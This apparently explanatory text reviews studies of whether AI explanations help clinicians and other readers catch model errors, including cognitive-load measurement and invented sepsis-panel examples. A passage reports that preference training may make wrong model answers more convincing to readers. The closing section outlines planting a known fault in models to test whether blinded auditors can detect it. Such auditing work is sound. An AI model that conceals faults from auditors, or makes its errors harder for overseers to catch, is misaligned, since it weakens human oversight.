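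An explanation can seem good to readers and still do harm if the answer is wrong. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people judge an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Participants who trusted the AI less and liked its explanations less tended to perform better. Scores were highest with the worst-rated heatmaps, though they did not differ significantly between types of explanation. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage that would shrink with a more accurate model.

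### Clinicians and a biased model

Between April 2022 and January 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

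| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model caused an 11-point drop, and the heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points. The 95% interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so the trial didn't show a benefit, but the result is also consistent with heatmaps undoing more than half of the drop.

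*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, gives the example of a biased model that had learned to recognise signs of age, such as low bone density, and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The heatmap highlighted the patient's collarbones and vertebrae. Pneumonia is in the lungs, so the heatmap showed the fault about as clearly as a heatmap can, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. They may not have looked at the heatmap or known that highlighted bone was a reason to discard the prediction. A sentence such as "this prediction is based on the patient's bones" might have worked better, but the trial used only images as explanations.

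Even when the AI is mostly right, explanations seem to add little for specialists. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In a study of 28 clinicians by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, more detailed explanations did not always improve breast cancer diagnosis.

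One form of automation bias is failing to look for evidence against a machine's answer. The eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues recorded where intensive-care physicians looked after an AI recommended doses for a simulated patient with sepsis. Their eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. So the physicians did respond to unsafe advice, but almost all of their extra attention went to the recommendation rather than to the four explanations beside it. The study included only 19 physicians, so it is tentative evidence about how clinicians check advice.

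Researchers can also make the explanation wrong without changing the answer. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the features and their scores, so that a patient's glucose might carry the score that belonged to age. They showed clinicians the shuffled list with the AI's insulin dose, without telling them the list was faulty. The shuffled list is a control, like the random highlights in the hotel-review experiment. A hospital that tried this with the sepsis panel would have to debrief the clinicians afterwards.

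### Clear models and missed mistakes

Readers may miss a model's errors because they don't understand the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model simple enough to understand completely would solve this problem. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either shown in full or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

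People who saw the clear model with two features were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People with a clear model could see the formula and could have worked out why, but they corrected the prediction less than people with a black box did. This apartment was invented, so their estimates couldn't be checked against a true price. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a clear model also made worse estimates than people with a black box, and people with no model made the best estimates.

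Information overload is a likely explanation, as the formula seems to have drawn people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the harmful effect of the clear model almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Clinicians could likewise record their own judgement before opening the sepsis panel, or the software could flag patients unlike those in the model's training data.

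The participants were laypeople estimating prices, and a nurse would probably notice something odd about a patient sooner than they noticed the three bathrooms. But the experiments show that readers who score well on a prediction test can still miss errors, even when the explanation is perfectly faithful.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that explanations often failed to improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieved alone. Fok and Weld argue that this happens because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer, and most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. Guo and colleagues dispute this view.

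Suppose, for example, that an AI says a maze has a route to the exit and draws the route. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can check a drawn one by following it with a finger. A person can accept the routes that work and spend effort only on mazes where the drawn route runs through a wall. Together, the person and the AI can outperform either one alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

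Small changes to the task remove the advantage. A drawn route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't help much, because the reader still has to find routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help.

The same kind of explanation can help readers check an AI model's answer on one task but not on another. Readers can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but they can't confirm that a film review is positive from highlighted praise alone, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. A list of reasons for a sepsis rating has a similar problem, since a high lactate level is consistent with sepsis but doesn't establish it.

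Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, the person and AI together beat either one alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed this, although in three the team did well with or without explanations. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, with the results already published. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how easy each explanation is to check before they know how people performed with it.

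Experiments that vary how hard an answer is to check offer more direct evidence. Fok and Weld cite maze experiments from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and others, in which highlighted routes made checking faster on average. Fok and Weld suggest that even an explanation showing 90% of the route might save enough effort to help.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that written explanations helped participants considerably on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten questions correctly, and each group had 20 people. In the table, "recovery" means that participants rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

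| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people agreed with more of the AI's right answers and also recovered from more of its wrong ones. If they had only become more willing to accept its answers, they would have recovered from fewer wrong ones, so this is good evidence that they got better at telling right from wrong. They were also the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. However, the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, so at least one is probably a copying error, and a larger study is needed to establish how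 much recovery improved.

On visual puzzles, explanations from a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not help. People who read them agreed with 84.2% of right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones. That was the lowest recovery rate of any group with AI support, though the groups did not differ significantly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. Checking a verbal argument against the passage may be easier than checking a description of shapes. The quality of the explanation also matters, since the experts' explanations of the LSAT questions helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. The experts' explanations came from an earlier study, and Fok and Weld had classed that study's explanations as not allowing verification.

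Readers also have to check the evidence themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations with links to sources reduced overreliance in some studies of people looking up information, but few participants inspected the evidence behind the links. A sepsis panel could link each reason to the laboratory result it came from, and the hospital could record how often clinicians opened the link.

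### Measuring whether readers can verify an answer

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a model's explanations help readers judge its answers. Balanced verifiability sorts answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader accepted it without the explanation. It then averages how often readers with the explanation judge correctly in each cell:

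balanced verifiability = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The labels stand for false positive, true negative, false negative and true positive, and describe the judgement made without the explanation. To apply the score to the sepsis panel, we assume each clinician judges every rating first without the panel and then with it. The figures in the last column are invented, but they add up to the acceptance rates in the earlier example.

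| Cell | Model's rating | Judgement without the panel | Correct judgement with the panel | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP | Wrong | Accepted | Now rejects it | 6% |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | Still rejects it | 44% |
| FN | Right | Rejected | Now accepts it | 78% |
| TP | Right | Accepted | Still accepts it | 98% |

The score is (0.06 + 0.44 + 0.78 + 0.98) / 4, or about 0.57. Someone who accepted everything would score 0.5. The cells also show that the panel led clinicians to accept more than half of the errors they had already caught, which the acceptance rates did not show.

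One weakness is that people are inconsistent. A nurse who accepted a wrong rating in the morning might reject it in the afternoon with no new information, and the change would wrongly raise the explanation's score. A control group could measure this inconsistency, as in two-round prediction tests.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether answers to competition-style maths problems were correct. Each student judged eight answers without the model's worked solutions and eight others with them. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the solutions (127 of 152 judgements) and 80.9% with them (123 of 152). The 95% interval for the difference is about −11 to +6 percentage points, assuming the judgements are independent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that justifications "can hurt", but a difference of four judgements is far too small to show this. The solutions may have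 added little because the students could already check most of the answers themselves.

### Making answers easier to check

For the rest of the study, Zhu and colleagues used language models as the readers. They first examined post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant. They followed two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, on four sets of questions, and concluded that post-training leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse. Their own detailed results don't support this. The score rose from the first version to the final one in all eight comparisons, and averaging them gives:

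| Share of correct judgements | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted at first | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Wrong answers rejected at first | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Right answers rejected at first | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Right answers accepted at first | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Almost all of the improvement came from right answers. Wrong answers that readers had at first rejected became more convincing in all eight comparisons. Zhu and colleagues emphasise a stage that trains models on which of two responses people prefer. On grade-school maths, readers of Tulu's solutions went on to catch 72% of the errors they had initially accepted before this stage, and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training makes wrong solutions more fluent and so removes clues. This is plausible, but the overall score fell at that stage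 only on grade-school maths and rose on the other three sets.

More capable models tended to score lower. On grade-school maths, Llama 3.1 8B answered 78% of questions correctly and scored 0.80 on verifiability, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% correctly and scored 0.57. When readers had at first accepted DeepSeek's answer, they caught only 7% of its errors. But a model that is right 96% of the time fails mostly on the hardest questions, where any reader would struggle, and it gets only about eight questions wrong in a set of 200. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 90% of competition maths questions correctly and had the highest verifiability of the seven models tested on them. To separate the quality of the explanations from the difficulty of the errors, researchers would need to compare models on the same wrong answers.

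Rewriting a solution in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language did not reliably help, and on grade-school maths it lowered the score every time. Two methods that added information did better:

- Reflect-and-rephrase compares a solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites it to point out where they disagree. It raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on maths but did not reliably help on factual questions.
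- Oracle-rephrase has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each factual claim and then marks the doubtful ones in the text. It raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

Both methods fit Fok and Weld's argument because they do part of the checking for the reader. The gains from oracle-rephrase are less surprising than they look, since an organisation with a stronger model to check the answers could ask that model the questions directly. Zhu and colleagues tested neither method on people.

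Explanations can also be trained on the decisions people make after reading them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on people deciding whether a human or an AI had written a text. With the text alone, they were right 50.2% of the time. Five ordinary kinds of explanation raised accuracy on human-written texts from 55% to between 60% and 63%, but none helped people recognise more than half of the AI-written texts. Explanations trained on human decisions raised overall accuracy to 63.8%, and most of their advantage came from helping people recognise AI-written texts.

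## Measuring cognitive load

In the invented sepsis trial, clinicians who saw the panel accepted 75% of the model's wrong ratings, compared with 50% without it. The panel may have given them so much to read that they lost track of the chart, or it may have looked so complete that they stopped reading the chart. A shorter panel would help if they were overloaded, but it might do nothing if they had stopped reading the chart. Acceptance rates can't distinguish between these problems, but measures of cognitive load can help if researchers interpret them together with accuracy.

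### Where the load comes from

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some ways of teaching work better than others. Working memory can hold only a few new items at once, and according to the theory, the demand on it comes from the material, how the material is presented and the effort of learning it.

Intrinsic load, the load from the material itself, depends on how many things a person has to consider together. A nurse can read four SHAP scores one at a time with little effort. It is much harder to work out why a high lactate raised this patient's score but barely moved the last patient's, because the nurse has to keep several features of both patients in mind. Knowledge reduces this load. An experienced nurse sees fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure as one familiar pattern rather than the three separate facts a student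 sees.

Presentation adds extraneous load. If the panel calls lactate "feature 7" and the key is on another screen, the nurse has to remember the number while looking for the key. A designer can remove this load without removing any information.

The effort of learning is called germane load, and some of it is desirable. For example, a nurse might notice that the time of the blood test keeps appearing among the reasons and try to work out what pattern the model has learned. Sweller and his colleagues later stopped treating this effort as a separate source of load, and now describe it as the working memory that people devote to the material itself. In either version of the theory, the explanation with the lowest load isn't necessarily the best one.

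Most instruments measure only total cognitive load, so researchers have to find its source by changing one thing at a time. If rearranging the explanation panel lowers the load, the presentation was adding to it. If the load falls only when they remove features from the panel, the content was too demanding. Researchers can then ask the nurses to predict the model's outputs without the panel, to test whether their effort taught them anything about the model.

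### Size and structure

Isaac Lage and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2019. They wrote if-then rules about the food and medicine of fictional aliens, so that participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge. Participants had to predict the rules' output, verify a suggested output, or say whether a change to the input would affect it. The researchers made the rules longer, repeated terms in them, or added new concepts that later rules relied on.

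People generally took longer with more complex rules, and new concepts slowed them down more than repeated terms did. The pattern was similar across the tasks and for both food and medicine. Accuracy changed much less than response time. Counting features or lines therefore only partly measures how demanding an explanation is. Adding an invented "inflammation index" to the sepsis panel might require more effort from nurses than adding another familiar laboratory value.

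In 2020, Ashraf Abdul and colleagues used a similar idea to control the load while training a model. Their system, COGAM, explains its predictions with line charts that show how each feature affects the output. They estimated a chart's load by counting the visual pieces a reader has to take in, so a line with several bends counts for more than a straight one. After calibrating the count against people's reading times, they trained models to balance it against accuracy. COGAM could improve either load or accuracy without worsening the other. But people may read a chart quickly and still misinterpret it, so their understanding of a model trained this way still has to be tested with comprehension questions.

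### Scoring a NASA-TLX response

In NASA-TLX, people rate a task they have just finished on six scales from 0 to 100. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988 for research in aviation. In the full version, people also pick the scale that contributed more to the workload from each of the 15 pairs of scales. Each scale's weight is the number of times they pick it.

weighted score = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

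raw score = Σ rating / 6

The table shows an invented response from a nurse who has just used the sepsis panel.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Frustration | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Total | 240 | 15 | 820 |

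The weighted score is 820 / 15, or about 55, and the raw score is 240 / 6, or 40. The weighted score is higher because the nurse gave the most weight to the scales she rated highest.

The performance scale is easy to misread because a high number means poor performance. If the nurse thought she had done well and marked 80 instead of 20, her raw score would rise from 40 to 50 and her weighted score from 55 to 63, although the task had not changed. Researchers can reduce such errors by keeping the definition of each scale on the screen.

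Many researchers leave out the pairs to save time. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) tested what this saves and loses. Participants from visualization research groups answered a question about a chart, then completed NASA-TLX with or without the pairs. They all then used the full questionnaire to rate the work of filling in the first one. Only 20 people finished. Ten had used the short version, seven the full one, and three a compact version with all the pairs on one page.

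The two main groups rated the chart task about equally, with average raw scores of 50 for the short version and 52 for the full one. But the weighted average in the group with the full version was 65. Comparing that with the other group's 50 would wrongly suggest that one group found the task much harder. Researchers who compare explanations therefore need to use the same scoring throughout.

The full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the short one, and people found it more frustrating (median ratings of 70 and 40). Pahr and Di Bartolomeo still recommend it because the weights show what each person found burdensome, and they suggest the compact version to reduce frustration. The groups are too small to settle the matter. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo also quote Hart's review of 29 studies comparing the two scores, in which the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes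 less and sometimes equally so. For most tests of explanations, the raw score is probably good enough.

Neither score separates the workload of using the explanation from the workload of the rest of the task. A nurse with a very complicated patient will report a high workload whatever the panel looks like, so a score of 55 is hard to interpret unless a comparison group judged similar patients without the panel.

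### One question, or a second task

In 1992 the psychologist Fred Paas introduced a scale on which people rate how much mental effort they invested, from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). Because the scale has only one question, a nurse can answer it after every patient, which would be impractical with NASA-TLX. Researchers can then see whether effort rises for the patients the model got wrong.

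The Paas scale measures the effort people put in, which may be less than the task requires. A nurse who gives up on a confusing panel after five seconds can accurately report very low effort. A single rating at the end of a session may also differ from the average of ratings made after each patient. Like ratings of clarity, ratings of effort are poor evidence that anyone understood the explanation.

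Researchers can measure load without asking people about it by giving them a second task. The nurse might have to press a pedal whenever a tone sounds while she reads the panel. If reading takes up most of her working memory, she will respond late or miss the tone.

load = reaction time while reading − reaction time with the tone alone

In an invented example, a nurse takes 300 milliseconds to respond to a tone when she has no other task, 420 while reading a patient's chart, and 500 while reading the chart and the panel. Her load score is the increase over the first figure, so the panel raises it by 80 milliseconds, from 120 to 200. But she could keep her reaction time low by reading less carefully, so researchers need to score her decisions too. The tones also interrupt her reading and may cause some of the difficulty they are supposed to measure. However, nurses on a ward already respond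 to alarms while they read, so this test may be more realistic than one in a quiet room.

### What response time can show

Software can record response times without disturbing participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists several studies that measured response times and one that asked participants whether the AI had seemed to speed up or slow down their work. Researchers usually measure the time from when a case appears to when the participant makes a decision. A few very slow responses can distort the mean, so researchers often report medians or analyse the logarithms of the times. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's study, the mean time for the full questionnaire was 252 seconds, while the median was 156.

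The main difficulty is interpreting decision times. A clinician may take a long time because the explanation is confusing or because it led them to something worth examining, and may decide quickly because the explanation is clear or because they didn't read it.

Practice changes response times as well. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested explanations on people who mark arousals, or brief awakenings, in overnight sleep recordings. The explanations slowed participants at first, but participants sped up as they got used to them. The study also required participants to engage with the explanations, which people at work might not do. A half-hour trial could therefore exaggerate how much an explanation slows people down in the long term.

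Studies of eye doctors suggest that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction can save time. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They decided significantly faster with a prediction and an explanation than with a prediction alone or no AI, though the explanation had only a small additional effect on accuracy. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, novice ophthalmologists took longer per image with the AI's prediction than without it, and maps explaining the prediction reduced the delay. An explanation that shows where to look may save the doctor from searching the whole image for what the AI found.

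This is less certain outside image-reading tests. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, examines efficiency in ophthalmologists' treatment decisions as well as their diagnoses, along with accuracy and how explanations fit into the workflow.

An average can also combine opposite effects. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found no significant change in clinicians' overall time. Less experienced clinicians were much faster with the system, while those with more than five years' experience took slightly longer. The less experienced group had only three people, so this pattern still needs to be tested in larger trials.

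### Breast-cancer clinicians and increasing detail

According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), explanations often raise clinicians' trust and confidence but frequently increase their cognitive load. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) added detail in stages to see where such an increase might come from. They asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to judge whether ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. The clinicians judged ten images without AI, ten with the AI's diagnosis, and ten at each of three levels of explanation. After each set with AI, they rated mental demand and stress on a five-point scale, using two questions from NASA-TLX.

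The table shows the change in each rating compared with seeing the diagnosis alone. Each level kept the information from the one before.

| Information added | Mental demand | Stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of each diagnosis | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Location of the suspected tumour | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Areas of high and low confidence | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Only the 0.39-point rise in stress was significant (p = 0.015), which is weak evidence given six comparisons. Stress also fell again at the most detailed level, which would be odd if the amount of information caused it. Rezaeian and colleagues write that this level increased mental demand, but estimated mental demand was lower than for the diagnosis alone and only 0.07 points higher than at the previous level.

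Every clinician went through the levels in the same order. Practice could have made the later levels feel easier and hidden a real increase in mental demand, while tiredness could have added to the stress.

The accuracy results don't show whether the extra stress was worthwhile, because the paper reports accuracy by the AI's stated confidence and not by the level of explanation. At least one of the printed figures is also probably a misprint, since a fall of 0.015 in accuracy is reported as significant (p = 0.020) but a fall of 0.087 in the same analysis is not (p = 0.675).

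### What eye movements record

Eye trackers record a person's gaze many times a second. Software then divides the recording into fixations, when the eyes rest on one point, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. The table gives the usual interpretation of each measure and some other causes.

| Measure | Usual interpretation | Other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider pupils | More mental effort | A darker screen or room, or strong emotion |
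| More fixations | Closer inspection, or uncertainty | More items on the screen |
| Longer fixations | Material that is harder to process | Small or blurred print |
| More saccades | Searching or re-reading | Related items placed far apart |
| Fewer blinks | More concentration | Humid air, or fewer shifts of gaze |

Pupil size is a particularly difficult measure of cognitive load to use, because pupils respond far more to light than to thought. An explanation that brightens the screen could shrink a reader's pupils even if the reader is working harder. Researchers can control for this by comparing the explanation with a scrambled version of the same brightness.

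Different measures of cognitive load can give different results for the same task. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, analysed data from 34 people who read news articles with no label, a one-line label saying that AI had helped to produce the article, or a detailed label. The one-line label increased total fixation time and the number of saccades, but the detailed label did not. Neither pupil size nor ratings on three of the NASA-TLX scales differed significantly between the conditions.

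Prajod and colleagues suggest that the short label made people curious without telling them enough, so they scrutinised the article. If so, the label changed where people put their attention but did not make the reading mentally harder. This is plausible, but the study may also have been too small to detect a modest change in pupil size or ratings. The labels disclosed the use of AI but did not explain a model's output, so the result cannot show how people respond to explanations. It does show that a trial with only a questionnaire could miss a change in how people read.

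### Intensive-care physicians

The eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues placed 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, and a nurse played by an experimenter. The physicians chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug, and could change them after seeing an AI's recommended doses beside four explanations. The explanations showed similar training examples, the expected value of different doses, predicted mortality, and the importance of each feature.

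As reported earlier, the physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not clearly look more at the explanations. They fixated on an explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe (95% interval 77 to 111) and 75 times when it was safe (59 to 90). That is a 25% increase, compared with 37% for the whole screen. With so few participants, the result is consistent with physicians either ignoring the explanations when the advice was unsafe or consulting them about a quarter more.

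The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall. As noted, their ratings didn't match their gaze, so the hospital can't use ratings to find out which explanations physicians read. The ratings could still be right, since a physician may need only a glance to get something useful from a simple chart and may stare at a confusing one.

The blink rates are harder to interpret. Physicians blinked an average of 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations, and 12.0 times while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. If fewer blinks mean more concentration, they concentrated less on the AI. However, reading small figures on paper also reduces blinking, and people tend to blink when they turn from one object to another. Neither blink rate nor the number of fixations predicted how far the AI's advice changed a physician's dose.

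### Dermatologists

A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found both more visual effort and better decisions with explanations. In the study, 76 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each judged 16 images with the AI's diagnosis, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named the visible features behind the diagnosis and outlined them on the image. Chanda and colleagues limited the set to 16 images because pilot participants tired after more than 20.

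Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average number of fixations per image also rose:

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues interpret more fixations as higher cognitive load. The dermatologists made about three more fixations when the display included outlines and text, but this is weak evidence of higher load because they had more to look at. The increase when they disagreed with the AI is more informative because they saw the same kind of display whether they agreed or disagreed. Even so, some images may have been hard enough to cause both the disagreement and the extra fixations.

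More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, as cognitive load theory would predict if expertise reduces the load from the material. The correlation between experience and number of fixations was −0.44 without explanations and −0.31 with them.

The explanations always came in the second round, so some of the improvement in accuracy could come from practice, although Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember individual medical images. The equipment also affected the fixation counts. When dermatologists agreed with the AI's diagnosis in the first round, webcams recorded 8.2 fixations per image and a dedicated eye tracker recorded 19.4. Researchers therefore can't compare counts from studies that used different equipment.

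### Checking an X-ray

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often people's eyes moved between the AI's answer and the evidence. Total fixations can't show whether people compared the two, and this count is a more direct measure. In the study, 56 medical students and physicians judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 images and wrong for six. Half the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for there, but did not give the AI's confidence or any further diagnosis.

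The table shows the results for the six images with wrong advice.

| | Without the card | With the card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze switches between advice and X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Accepted the advice without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Correctly rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card clearly increased the number of switches, and the increase was larger when the advice was wrong. People also looked at the X-ray for longer, though this was about the same share of their total time.

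The benefit for decisions is much less certain. Each group judged about 168 images with wrong advice, so the difference in correct rejections is nine judgements. Treating all the judgements as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −5 to +16 percentage points. Han and colleagues don't claim that the card improved accuracy, and they warn that extra switching may reflect uncertainty or a more demanding display.

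The figures for accepting advice without a check also need careful interpretation. The study counted a check only if a participant enlarged part of the X-ray or opened the card, which only one group had. A participant who studied the X-ray without clicking on anything would count as not having checked it.

### Reading load and accuracy together

The same load score can accompany good or bad decisions, so researchers should interpret it alongside the share of the model's errors that readers catch. Overall accuracy is not enough, because clinicians who accept every output of a good model can be accurate with almost no load. The table compares readers who have an explanation with a control group that doesn't.

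| | Readers catch more errors | Readers catch fewer errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load falls | The explanation makes checking easier | Readers may have stopped checking |
| Load rises | The explanation prompts useful checking | The explanation may overload or distract readers |

People can save effort by not checking the AI's work. One participant in the sleep study came to trust the AI enough to examine only the arousals it had flagged, skipping the rest of the recording. This removes false alarms efficiently but can't reveal arousals the AI missed. The AI would probably still have looked successful on a workload questionnaire.

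A study of 87 optometrists found a less extreme version of the same problem. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the optometrists decided which glaucoma patients needed an urgent referral, they were right 60% of the time with AI and 51% without it. The AI alone was right 80% of the time. Explanations did not improve on the AI's recommendation, and those generated after the prediction made optometrists more likely to follow wrong advice. AI support did not increase their workload, according to an earlier paper on the study, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), so a hospital that measured only workload would have missed these problems.

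Combining load and accuracy into one number can hide the problem again. In 1993 Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer proposed an efficiency score:

efficiency = (z for performance − z for effort) / √2

Here z is the distance from the average in standard deviations. A nurse whose effort and number of errors caught are both one standard deviation above average has an efficiency of (1 − 1) / √2 = 0. A nurse who is one standard deviation below average on both measures also scores 0. The hospital would want to treat these nurses very differently, so it should keep the two measures separate.

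In the invented sepsis trial, the hospital could use the Paas scale and record how long clinicians look at the patient's chart. The table gives two invented results that would be consistent with the acceptance rates.

| On wrong ratings | Without the panel | With the panel: possibility A | With the panel: possibility B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 5.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Time looking at the chart | 60 seconds | 25 seconds | 60 seconds |
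| Wrong ratings caught | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Under possibility A, clinicians probably stopped checking, so the hospital could have them record their own judgement before the panel opens. Under possibility B, they kept reading the chart and worked harder but caught fewer errors, so the hospital should try a shorter or clearer panel.

Possibility A could also arise if clinicians found the panel convincing so quickly that they saw no need to read further. To investigate this, the hospital could compare the time clinicians spent on the chart when the rating was right and when it was wrong. In the studies of dermatologists and X-rays, people looked harder when they disagreed with the AI or its advice was wrong. Suppose clinicians without the panel spend 15 seconds longer on wrong ratings than on right ones. If clinicians with the panel spend the same time on both, the panel has probably stopped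 them from noticing that anything is wrong. If they also spend longer on wrong ratings but then accept them, they have noticed a problem and dismissed it because of the panel, and making them spend longer on the chart may not help.

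## Testing auditors who search a model for hidden faults

An auditor may have to find out whether a model has a fault without knowing what kind to look for, whereas a nurse judging a single sepsis rating knows which output to doubt. Researchers can test whether explanations help auditors with this search by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know about it can find it.

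### How to plant a fault

A full test has five steps:

1. Train some models to have a known fault, and confirm that it affects their behaviour.
2. Train other models in a similar way but without the fault.
3. Give the models to auditors who don't know which ones are faulty or what the fault is.
4. Randomly assign the auditors different tools, such as chat alone or chat with explanations.
5. Score the auditors' reports against the known answers.

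Researchers can ask auditors only whether a model is faulty, or also ask them to name the fault or explain its cause. Guo and colleagues' pair of models, only one of which was trained on toxic comments, is a small test of the first kind, which is the easiest.

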